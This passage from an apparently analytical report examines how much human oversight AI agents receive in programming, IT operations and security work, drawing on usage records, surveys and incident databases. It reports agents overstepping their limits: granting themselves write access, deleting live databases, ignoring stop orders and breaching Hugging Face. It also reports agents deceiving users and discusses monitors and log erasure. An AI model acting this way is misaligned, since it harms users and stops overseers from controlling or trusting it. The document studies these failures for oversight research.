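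The two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The rise in interruptions therefore suggests that people are still paying attention. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns of around ten actions each. If interruptions are independent, interrupting 5% of turns means at least one interruption in about 19% of such sessions, and interrupting 9% means at least one in about 31%.

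So people are changing how they oversee agents, not simply overseeing them less. Giving up step-by-step approval may also reduce safety very little, since the paid testers in Anthropic's later study missed most of the dangerous commands.

Still, many interruptions have nothing to do with misbehaviour. Most commonly, in 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. These records cannot show what share of an agent's unwanted actions either style of oversight catches.

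To interrupt an agent, a user also has to notice the problem while the agent is working. A user would probably notice an agent rewriting the wrong file for ten minutes, but could easily miss one permission change among forty commands. Manual approval would at least have shown the user that change.

Longer turns are harder to watch. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, from which Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that users' growing trust may have contributed. It is unclear from the records whether users based that trust on checked work or on the absence of complaints. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined.

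Some people also divide their attention among several agents. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more at once at some point each week. Someone doing this can follow each agent for at most a third of the time on average, even when all are doing ordinary programming.

Agents provide some oversight by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Asking helps when an agent is unsure, but it would not have helped the hypothetical shop, whose agent treated the wider permissions as an ordinary step in restarting a program. An agent pursuing an aim its user did not share would have even less reason to ask.

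People's involvement also depends on the product they use. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, compared similar work done in different products (Anthropic, 2026). The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange in the chatbot and its companion product Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Anyone can read a blog post, and its author can check it before publishing. People were therefore willing to let an agent do highly visible work without intervening when they could inspect the result at the end.

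The same report rated autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the highest ratings went to outputs such as apps, websites, games and presentations. These ratings are weaker evidence against the forecast than they appear, because the scale mainly measures how many choices the model makes for itself, while the forecast depends on how little supervision it has. An agent that restarts servers all night according to a fixed rule makes few choices, but it has less supervision than one that designs a website while its user watches.

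### From writing software to running it

The records also give some evidence about timing. Anthropic found that over the seven months to April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions that mainly involved operating software (including deploying, configuring and monitoring it) rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Agents were already common in programming when their use in operations was still growing. This fits the sequence that Catalini and colleagues proposed, from work that is easy to check towards work that is harder to check.

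Codex is also used heavily in operations. At companies where Johnston and colleagues had good data on job titles, "engineering operations" made up the largest share of Codex's output at most levels of seniority. The category includes running scheduled jobs, setting up live systems and investigating outages. It also includes routine handling of code changes, such as merging one programmer's work with another's, so its share overstates how much server work Codex does.

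The people in the Claude Code sessions made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. This division could matter more in operations than in programming. In the hypothetical shop, restarting the program was a sensible plan, and the trouble came from the permission change the agent made while carrying it out. A person who leaves the commands to the agent could easily approve the plan and never see that change.

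Users who knew more about a task also let the agent do more. Each prompt led to about 12 actions in sessions where Claude rated the user an expert, compared with about five where it rated the user a novice. Experts may delegate more because they can judge the result, or they may write more precise instructions, which would let the agent work longer without help.

Stein's data show agents gaining power to change things. Tools that act made up 36% of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Most tools that act served occupations with medium stakes, such as computer systems administration.

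An agent with a tool for deleting files may still have to ask permission every time, so this growth does not mean that people leave those agents unsupervised. Some of the growth was also in more visible work. The number of MCP servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and people generally notice when money leaves their account.

### What the records leave out

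Each provider sees only its own customers' usage. Companies that run a downloadable model on their own machines may send no usage data to anyone. They may choose this setup to keep sensitive systems private, and infrastructure and security are among their most sensitive systems. Stein's collection has a similar gap, because it covers public tools and misses those that companies build for themselves. It will also become less useful if agents start to write their own tools as they need them.

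The analyses of coding agents leave out much of the unattended work even when the provider has the data. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions excluded non-interactive use, which the company describes as a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues also excluded non-interactive runs when they measured how long Codex works. Such runs would include a server agent that a timer starts at three in the morning.

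Anthropic could not link separate API calls into sessions. If the shop's agent read an error message, changed a permission and restarted a program, each call might look harmless when scored alone. Only the sequence would show that the agent gave itself access it did not need. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to jobs with many steps. A programming agent that edits files 500 times is a hundred times as likely to appear as a server agent that needs five commands, even if each does one job and both run unattended.

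Downloads are an even less direct measure. Stein's figures count installations and assume that each one means one use of every tool on the server. They may reflect what developers are trying out more than what companies rely on. Where Smithery had usage counts, IT tools made up 80% of use, compared with 90% of downloads, so downloads probably exaggerate programming's lead somewhat.

These gaps could reverse a comparison between fields. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 programming agents (30%) and 500 of 1,000 server agents (50%) run unattended. If usage records capture 20% of the unattended server agents and 90% of every other group, they would show 270 of 900 programming agents running unattended (30%) and 100 of 550 server agents (18%).

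Such a gap is unlikely to explain away programming's early lead, which appears in data from two competing developers as well as in public tools and skill files. The records therefore support the view that agents spread first where people can check their work, more than the view that they spread first where deployers take a lack of reported problems as success. They also fit the view that logs can substitute for human monitoring, since programming leaves a detailed record of every change. The evidence on where agents run with nobody watching is much weaker. The health checks show that some background work already has very high autonomy, but no published record compares human involvement in server work and customer service at equal stakes.

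## Surveys and forecasts: IT operations and security operations

AI developers can't see whether their customers review an agent's work afterwards, but customers can report this in surveys. Surveys from 2026 suggest that agents are common in IT operations, though only a minority of organisations are comfortable letting them act without a person's approval. Most of these surveys come from companies that sell software for running or monitoring computer systems. Small differences in wording can also make similar attitudes look like enthusiasm in one survey and reluctance in another.

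### Companies want autonomy but hesitate to grant it

*Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 90% of companies want to move toward autonomous IT operations over the next two years, but 77% say their own organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. At least 67% therefore hold both views.

These views are compatible because most of the companies want AI to propose the work while people oversee the key decisions. Only a minority want IT that manages itself. On the five-level scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang, most want the user to be an approver rather than an observer.

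The figures come from Riverbed's *Global Survey 2026* (2026). Riverbed sells software for monitoring IT systems, so it benefits if companies worry about what they can't see. According to Lagonsin's *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* (2026), Riverbed surveyed 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries.

Sources report the 77% result differently. Lagonsin writes that respondents called their organisation "hesitant" to let AI decide without approval. Kobie (2026), in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*, writes that organisations "didn't want" to allow it. According to the headline of The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), 77% require human approval. A hesitant company might still let an agent restart a server by itself, but a company that requires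 approval would not. Riverbed's marketing chief also uses the word "hesitant", so the weaker version is safer.

Accounts also differ on how much work is already automated. Lagonsin and Pogorelec both report that 19% of companies' IT operations are automated, while Kobie writes that one in five organisations run automated IT operations. If the first reading is right, a typical company has automated about a fifth of the work, but agents probably do less than that because ordinary software does some of the automated work.

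About half of the companies (51%) say they lack enough oversight of their agents' performance and reliability. Pogorelec points out that this gives them a concrete reason to keep a person at the approval step. *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 63% of Riverbed's respondents still increased their spending on AI, even as hesitation rose by four percentage points.

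### About a quarter would leave agents alone

A survey by Cisco, which makes networking equipment, seems to contradict Riverbed's. *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role* (Desmond, 2026) describes the survey's 1,000 respondents as IT and network operations leaders. The 80% consists of 56% who would accept AI in such a role only if a person approved its actions, and 24% who are comfortable with AI acting on the network with no human oversight.

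That 24% is close to the 23% of Riverbed's respondents who did not report hesitation. The questions and samples differ, so the match may be partly luck, but the two surveys' results are closer than their headlines suggest. Riverbed emphasised the majority who want approval, while Cisco, which promotes what it calls "AgenticOps", combined that majority with the people who would do without approval.

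Far more people accept autonomy when a survey question allows for exceptions. In Cisco's survey, 82% of respondents were comfortable letting AI make some categories of change to live networks on its own. This fits the delegation inequality, in which a deployer hands over a task when the loss from a failure is small enough. A manager could also honestly report both hesitating over autonomous AI and letting an agent adjust server settings every night.

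According to Desmond, 51% of respondents to Cisco's survey now use agents in live systems to take corrective action in real time, not only to give advice. Cisco (2026) describes the same 51% more loosely as organisations that have deployed agents in production, and puts the number of respondents at 1,396. Neither source shows how many of those actions a person approved first.

The technology news site VentureBeat asked its readers a narrower question about whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 32% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed this for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were building towards it, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

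A month earlier, only 20% had expected to keep human review. Some of the change could come from who answered, because VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups and the August group had only 140 people. But support for unreviewed changes also fell among people with the final say on buying AI, from 88% to 61%. If attitudes can change that much in a month, a single survey is a weak basis for predicting what companies will allow in 2028.

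Among the same readers, 61% of those whose organisations tested agents before release said that an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. The figure covers only these visible failures, so it is a poor guide to how often agents fail unseen.

### Agents in IT operations compared with other work

*The pulse of agentic AI in 2026*, a report by the monitoring company Dynatrace, comes closest to comparing the forecast's low-visibility work with customer service. Its respondents most often deployed agents in IT operations and DevOps (72%), followed by software engineering (56%) and customer support (51%), according to Data Centre Solutions' *The role of observability in the evolution of agentic AI*. They expected the highest returns from system monitoring, cybersecurity and data processing. Dynatrace's report also describes agents as expanding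 rapidly beyond IT operations, which would put IT operations early in the sequence.

This ranking differs from the usage records, in which programming leads by a wide margin. Both can be correct, because a company with one agent monitoring its servers and 500 programmers using coding agents counts once in each category of the survey, while the programmers would produce nearly all of its tool calls. The sample may also favour IT operations. Dynatrace surveyed 919 senior leaders responsible for agents at large companies, and it sells software to the people who run such companies' systems.

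Organisations can use agents in a field without letting them act unsupervised. Dynatrace reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions across all fields. That is close to the 73% of tool calls in Anthropic's records that appear to involve a human, although one decision may take many calls. Data Centre Solutions adds that fully autonomous agents make only 13% of decisions. If most of that 13% is in IT operations, it would support the forecast, but an even spread across fields would count against it.

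Dynatrace's later survey of 1,202 technology leaders covers visibility more directly. Mitchell (2026), in *Australia lags peers on AI observability, Dynatrace says*, reports that 87% of organisations use agents in IT operations and in observability, which means working out what software is doing from the data it produces. Only 27% have visibility into the agents' decisions. If both percentages refer to all organisations, at least 60% use agents without visibility into their decisions.

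That is the best support in these surveys for the worry behind the forecast. But a company that can't see why an agent restarted a server may still have a complete record that it did. Dynatrace also sells the kind of product that would close the gap it reports.

### What operations agents may do

The academic paper *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed picture of how companies limit their agents. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results are based on the 86 survey responses about agents in live or pilot use.

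Most of those agents took few steps before a person intervened. Of the 60 with data, 68% took at most ten and 47% took fewer than five. Among 31 respondents who described how they evaluated agents, 74% relied on experts, operators or users to judge the output, 52% used another AI model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. With only 31 answers, the 74% figure could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

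Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks and warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Several of the researchers work at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and technology companies helped fund the study. The data are a year old, and Codex users have since given agents much longer tasks, so the ten-step figure probably described typical practice better in 2025 than it does now.

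A ten-step limit offers little protection against misbehaviour that is hard to notice, because the shop's agent could widen its permissions and restart the program in two or three steps.

Four of the interviewed teams used agents in IT operations. The table below lists their controls and those of Figma, a design software company. The last column is a judgement about what each arrangement could miss and does not come from the sources.

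| Agent's work | What it may do, and who or what checks it | What could still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting incidents for software engineers | It can read but not change live systems, and engineers review its bug reports | A fault that it leaves out of a report |
| Advising on how to keep services running | It recommends actions, and engineers carry them out | A harmful step in a plausible recommendation |
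| Helping with incidents in live systems | Its access mirrors the user's, and a second model sends doubtful answers to experts | A confident mistake |
| Maintaining infrastructure | It explores freely in an isolated test environment, and changes face automated checks before they go live | A harmful change that no check covers |
| Investigating security alerts at Figma | It searches past incidents, checks company systems and prepares code fixes | Evidence that it never looked for |

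The first agent shows how a company can use an agent on live systems without giving it much power. It works through an interface that hides details of those systems, and it produces a report. If it names the wrong program as the cause, an engineer who investigates will probably find out. It could still do harm by leading engineers away from the real fault, but it could not widen its own permissions.

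The third arrangement depends on a judge model correctly flagging doubtful answers. Experts also check a random sample of the confident ones. Suppose the agent gives 1,000 answers, the judge flags 100 as doubtful and experts sample 5% of the other 900. People then see 145 answers, leaving 855 unseen. If ten of the confident answers are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 40%.

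Of the 20 agents that Pan and colleagues studied, only the infrastructure agent was allowed to explore without a fixed workflow, and only inside the test environment. This fits both sides of the argument. The agent, the freest of the 20, did work that few outsiders would see, but its owners gave it that freedom where automated checks could catch errors before they reached anyone.

The teams' reasons for starting with internal users also complicate the forecast. The teams told the researchers that errors inside the company do less damage and that human oversight is easier to arrange there. Colleagues can see an internal agent's mistakes, but the company may not report them publicly. Public incident counts could therefore be too low even if every company detected its own agents' misbehaviour.

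### Security operations

Figma's security agents take over much of the work between an alert and a decision, according to InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026). They investigate the alert, look for similar past incidents, check company systems and sometimes write a code fix. Engineers resolve complex alerts about 70% faster as a result.

An engineer can read a proposed code fix line by line, but it is harder to notice that an agent ignored a second suspicious login, because someone would have to repeat part of the investigation and lose some of the time the agent saved. Figma's agents also learn from earlier investigations, so if an agent wrongly concludes that a certain kind of login is harmless, it could repeat the mistake on every similar alert.

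Figma's example supports the forecast that security teams will give agents important work, but not yet the stronger forecast that they will let agents work unsupervised. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) describes a similar pattern beyond Figma, with AI fast becoming a mainstay of security operations centres while trust lags and security leaders want to introduce AI in a "controlled manner".

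The most useful number for security work would be the share of alerts that an agent closes without an analyst opening them. A team could require approval for every account lock and code change and still let the agent dismiss thousands of alerts alone. The team would then look cautious in a survey about autonomous actions, even though wrongly dismissing an alert can be the most damaging mistake.

### Caution on paper and autonomy in practice

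*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers in which more than half reported having AI that can act without a person, and 87% thought their controls should work better. Stated caution has evidently not kept AI from acting alone, partly because companies make exceptions for low-risk work and partly because many have no clear rule about when AI may act alone. In Dynatrace's agent survey, 45% had difficulty defining when agents may act by themselves and when they need approval, and 42% cited limited real-time visibility for tracing what agents did.

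Riverbed found that 36% of technical specialists were highly confident in their organisation's AI governance, compared with 42% of all respondents. Specialists also favour human supervision more than leaders do. A year earlier, Riverbed (2025) reported a wider gap on a different question, with 42% of business leaders but only 25% of specialists saying their organisation was fully prepared for AI projects.

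One explanation follows from the delegation inequality. A specialist who repairs an agent's small errors every week notices more failures than an executive who hears only about outages. If the specialist notices six failures in ten and the executive one in ten, the specialist sees the same agent doing six times as much damage. The executive, who usually decides how much autonomy to grant, would then have the poorer information, and the company could come to treat a lack of reported failures as success.

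But specialists may have other reasons for caution. Autonomous operations could threaten their jobs, and they would have to clean up after a failure. Leaders may also know about safeguards elsewhere in the company that engineers have never seen. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by surveying both groups about how many agent errors they had seen in the past month and comparing the answers with company records.

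Pressure to drop human approvals is growing. IBM's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) argues that when agents make thousands of decisions a day, "control can no longer hinge on human approval gates". IBM, which sells AI software and consulting, recommends that companies decide in advance what agents can access, when they must stop and how auditors can trace their decisions. Security experts argued similarly at the Black Hat conference in August, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026).

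Limits built into a system could well protect the hypothetical shop better than a half-asleep engineer approving commands. The danger is removing approvals before those limits and records exist, and judging by Dynatrace's 27%, many companies could do so. But when VentureBeat asked readers which single investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review, slightly more than the 26% who chose monitoring tools.

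Even where agents still need approval to act, fewer people may be around to notice problems. APMdigest's *Operator to Orchestrator* describes a survey by the IT management company SolarWinds in which staff reported spending less time on incident response and more on strategy and prevention. Much of the appeal of AI in this work is that it can fix faults before employees notice them, and 34% of Riverbed's respondents called their teams extremely effective at using it that way. An employee would be unable to tell whether an agent had repaired a fault properly or by weakening security.

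### Forecasts and their record

Respondents' expectations differ enormously, partly because the surveys use different words for the goal.

| Survey | Date | Expectation or aim | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2026 | 84% expect a "fully AI-led operating model" within twelve months | September 2027 |
| Riverbed | October 2026 | 21% expect full autonomy within a year | October 2027 |
| Riverbed | October 2026 | 90% want to move toward autonomous IT operations over two years | October 2028 |
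| SolarWinds | May 2026 | 35% expect mostly or almost entirely automated IT operations in two to three years | May 2028 to May 2029 |
| Dynatrace | November 2026 | 44% are targeting fully autonomous operations within five years | November 2031 |

The SolarWinds figure comes from a survey of 1,040 IT professionals, reported in *Automation will reshape IT operations within three years* (Alsop, 2026). Cisco's 84% and Riverbed's 21% cover almost the same period, so they can both be right only if "AI-led" means something much weaker than "full autonomy". A person might still approve every change in an AI-led network. All four surveys come from companies that could sell more if their customers expected rapid automation.

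Adoption in this field has been slower than expected. In 2024, system administrators overestimated how much they would be using AI, according to a report by the software company Action1 described in Muncaster (2026), *AI and Automation Fall Short of Sysadmin Expectations*. IEEE ComSoc's *IDC Survey of Networking Leaders* likewise found progress stalling despite ambitious goals. These shortfalls are a good reason to discount Cisco's 84%. They are weaker evidence about 2028, because agents are far more capable now than in 2024, and their unreliability may have been what held companies back.

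### What would settle the forecast by 2028

Even if these expectations came true, they would not show that agents gained autonomy first where few people watch. For example, IT operations could become fully autonomous in 2028, a year after customer service. To test which came first, researchers would have to ask the same organisations about pairs of tasks with similar potential losses, such as issuing a $200 refund and changing a server setting that could cause $200 of damage.

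For each task, the organisation would report the month it first let an agent act without approval and how many of the agent's last 100 actions a person inspected afterwards. For security operations, researchers could ask how many of the agent's last 100 dismissed alerts an analyst had opened. Specialists should answer these questions, and researchers should check their answers against system records where possible.

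Suppose 300 organisations use agents for both tasks in a pair. If 180 of them (60%) gave the server agent autonomy first, that would clearly support the forecast, since the margin of error would be about six percentage points. If most gave the refund agent autonomy first, the forecast would be wrong for those tasks. An even split would suggest that visibility matters little once stakes are equal.

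The researchers should also ask what persuaded each organisation to stop approving the agent's actions. A random check of 300 actions would be evidence for that decision. If a company relied instead on three months without a complaint, it would be assuming that no complaints meant no problems, and its server agent would deserve a closer audit.

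## Incident databases: what gets noticed and by whom

Surveys can show what companies let their agents do, but not what goes wrong afterwards or who notices. Researchers rely on incident databases for that. An incident may enter a database because a journalist wrote about it, a user posted it online, a developer disclosed it or a law required someone to report it. In all of these situations, someone had to notice the misbehaviour and have a reason to tell others.

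### Press reports

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that groups published reports about the same event into one numbered incident. Anyone can submit a report, and well-known events attract many. A spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent has 34 reports in the database's *AI agent systems* listing. AIAAIC, a similar archive, also includes controversies.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, compared 16 incidents from the AI Incident Database and 20 from AIAAIC that had "agent" in their titles. Only six appeared in both archives, so each lacked most of the other's cases, even though all of them were already public.

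The OECD's monitor uses software to group news articles into events and classify each event as an incident, if harm has occurred, or a hazard, if harm could plausibly occur. For example, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* is a single entry about a study that documented nearly 700 cases. All 15 articles in the entry were about that study, but the software classified 14 as describing an incident and one as describing a hazard.

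News reports can also be wrong. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents check 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source they could find, such as a company's own investigation. The agents corrected 76 records, usually by changing a number, a date or the name of a model, and found two that conflicted with their sources. In one, an AI agent was blamed in a headline for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

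Missing cases are probably a bigger problem than false ones, because people seldom publicly report misbehaviour that did no harm. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records from the press, court documents, security advisories and other public sources. In 38 of them, a generative AI system misbehaved without an attacker's involvement, and 34 of those 38 harmed someone. It is hard to believe that nine in ten misbehaviours do harm, so most of the harmless ones are presumably missing.

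The registry's contents also depend heavily on who publishes. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn that readers cannot tell from their counts how often agents fail.

Neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC records how much autonomy an agent had, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues inferred it from the reports behind 695 incidents, using a broad definition of an agent that includes chatbots. They rated autonomy as low in 453 cases and high in 242. In 25% of the low-autonomy cases and 16% of the high-autonomy cases, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people.

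Wang, Zhu and colleagues caution against comparing incident figures, since failures that no one noticed rarely reach the archives. If misbehaviour is harder to notice when agents act alone, the databases may undercount it. When the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report containing invented references, an academic could find them because the report was published. If a change on a private server goes unnoticed, outsiders have no published record to check.

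### Users' posts on X

The study that the OECD's monitor counted as one incident was *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It looked for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It also counted behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, so most of its cases need not meet that definition.

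The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420, which the study calls transcripts.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot, and an ordinary error had to be the less plausible explanation for what it showed. In total, 895 posts scored at least 5. After the researchers merged posts about the same event, 698 incidents remained.

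The total depends a good deal on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so requiring a 6 would have left 182. In a test on 52 posts, the model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But relevant posts were rare in the full collection, so even a small error rate could matter. If the model wrongly accepted one in a thousand irrelevant posts, about 183 of the 895 posts would be false positives.

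The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested whether growing attention could explain this by comparing the increase with two others. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that reacted negatively to AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Growing attention alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the increase in incidents, unless people also became more likely to post good evidence.

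Neither comparison measures how much people used agents. Several new models suited to agents came out during those months, as did OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents. If people gave agents 4.9 times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, the number of incidents per task did not change. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use, changed reporting habits or a greater tendency to scheme could each have contributed.

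One of the study's cases closely resembles the hypothetical shop. An agent running on Google's Gemini edited a settings file in a code repository to change its own access from read to write. The case is in the study because a user saw the edit and posted about it. If no user is watching an agent, no user will post about it, however many permissions it changes.

Even when staff notice such a change, their employer may not let them share it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list confidentiality among the reasons for under-reporting, along with users who don't recognise what they are seeing. They also found no clear cases in which a model's written reasoning misrepresented its real reasoning, possibly because people rarely notice this outside experiments. The study still found 698 incidents, far more than the press-based collections did, and only a small fraction of them were in the AI Incident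 Database.

### Developers' disclosures

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44. METR found 18 in its own tests of what models can do. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened during real use. Companies shared the other two anonymously.

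Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's testing and behaviour, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share could easily reflect how much it publishes, since a developer that published nothing would have no public cases. The 44 cases are also a selection, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and listed only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

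METR had an AI model grade each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. In 25 cases the agent showed both. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

METR reports that none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44 cases. This supports the view that logs can replace people, at least for the cases METR knows about. But METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or chose not to report, and an agent that did erase its logs would be less likely to appear in the catalogue.

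Whether someone applies the monitoring also matters. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the UK's AI Security Institute had no purpose-built real-time monitoring for one of its own evaluations.

### Reporting laws

A legal duty to report could bring out cases that companies would prefer to keep quiet. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The National Law Review gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. Cal OES also accepts confidential reports from the public.

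The law covers few kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model
- loss of control that kills or injures someone
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring

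The last category also requires that the deception show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compared these categories with the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It concluded that the first three did not apply and that the fourth was doubtful.

State officials reached a similar conclusion. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026, Mission Local), an emergency office official told an August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The public learned of it anyway because Hugging Face, the victim, had announced it on 16 July and OpenAI accepted responsibility days later, as KQED reported.

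OpenAI opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues also think the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents (*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

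The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but only once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. This leaves a different gap, for incidents involving unreleased models. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach mainly to an internal research model that it never released. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the Act's deadlines run from two to 15 days, which they consider too slow for an emergency.

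The hypothetical shop would have nothing to report in California, because it does not develop powerful models and its agent injured nobody. The loss of PocketOS's database also fell far short of $1 billion in damage. The law adds little pressure to look for incidents, because the 15 days begin when a developer discovers one. Confidential reports may help officials, but they do not add to public counts.

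### Fourteen incidents and how they came to light

The table lists 14 well-documented incidents from 2025 and 2026, excluding evaluations and attacks. Most details come from Shaffer Shane and colleagues and from the two studies led by researchers named Wang. Lags marked "probably" are estimates based on what happened.

| What the agent did | Type of work | How it came to light | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
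| Deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes (Replit) | Programming | The agent told its user | Probably hours or less |
| Deleted PocketOS's live database and backups | Programming | The service failed | Almost none |
| Deleted and recreated part of an AWS service (Kiro, disputed by Amazon) | Running live systems | The service failed | Probably minutes |
| Destroyed the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a course provider | Running live systems | The user | Probably hours or less |
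| Deleted about 15 years of family photographs | Tidying files | The user missed a folder | Probably minutes |
| Emptied a whole drive when asked to clear a cache | Programming | The user | Probably minutes |
| Deleted over 200 emails and ignored orders to stop | Managing email | The user was watching | None |
| Bought eggs when asked only to find cheap ones | Shopping | The user | Probably hours or less |
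| Invented a company policy (Cursor) | Customer service | Customers complained | Probably days |
| Published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code | Programming | The volunteer | Probably days |
| Gave itself write access to a code repository | Programming | The user | Unknown |
| Added a paid subscription to a live database without permission | Programming | The user | Unknown |
| Pretended to be a different AI model | General assistance | The agent confessed | Seven hours |
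| Wrote faulty access controls (Lovable) | Programming | Outsiders, after release | Long enough for over 170 applications to ship |

Ten of the 14 incidents were hard to miss. Seven destroyed data or stopped a service, and the other three involved a purchase, a customer or a public attack. The four less noticeable cases are at the bottom of the table, and three of them come from users' posts on X.

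In nearly every case, the agent's user or someone it had affected noticed the problem. None of the accounts credits an audit or a program that monitored the agent, although the outage presumably set off alarms at Amazon. Companies whose monitors catch an agent in time have little reason to announce it, so the table probably understates how well monitoring works.

A larger collection shows a similar pattern to the 14, which are not a random sample. Wang, Alam and colleagues identified 72 incidents in which agents did harm in ordinary use. Data was lost in 32 of them, while unwanted disclosure of data and escapes from containment came next, with ten each. Sixty-two of the 72 involved no attacker, and the agent typically missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

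These cases count against the simple inference that misbehaviour in low-visibility work goes unnoticed. If an agent destroys a server, people will find out even if nobody was watching it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of 36 real failures of AI systems of all kinds, found that infrastructure failures were the easiest to detect because they set off standard alarms for high error rates. People typically learned of them within minutes or hours.

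Other failures in that study took much longer to find. In 53% of the 36 cases no alarm went off, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The median delay was 72 hours, and one class of failure took months to find. The shop's widened permissions would probably be among these slower cases.

Highly visible failures are also weak evidence of misalignment. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the more severe harms in their collection, such as deleted databases, could often have resulted from misunderstood instructions. An agent secretly pursuing its own aims would have good reason to avoid such obvious damage, so the best-documented incidents may be the least informative about the misbehaviour that worries people most.

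### What a low count can mean

Wang, Alam and colleagues sorted 199 agent incidents by where the agent worked. Coding agents accounted for 67, customer-facing agents for five and cloud operations agents for two. They had no separate category for security operations.

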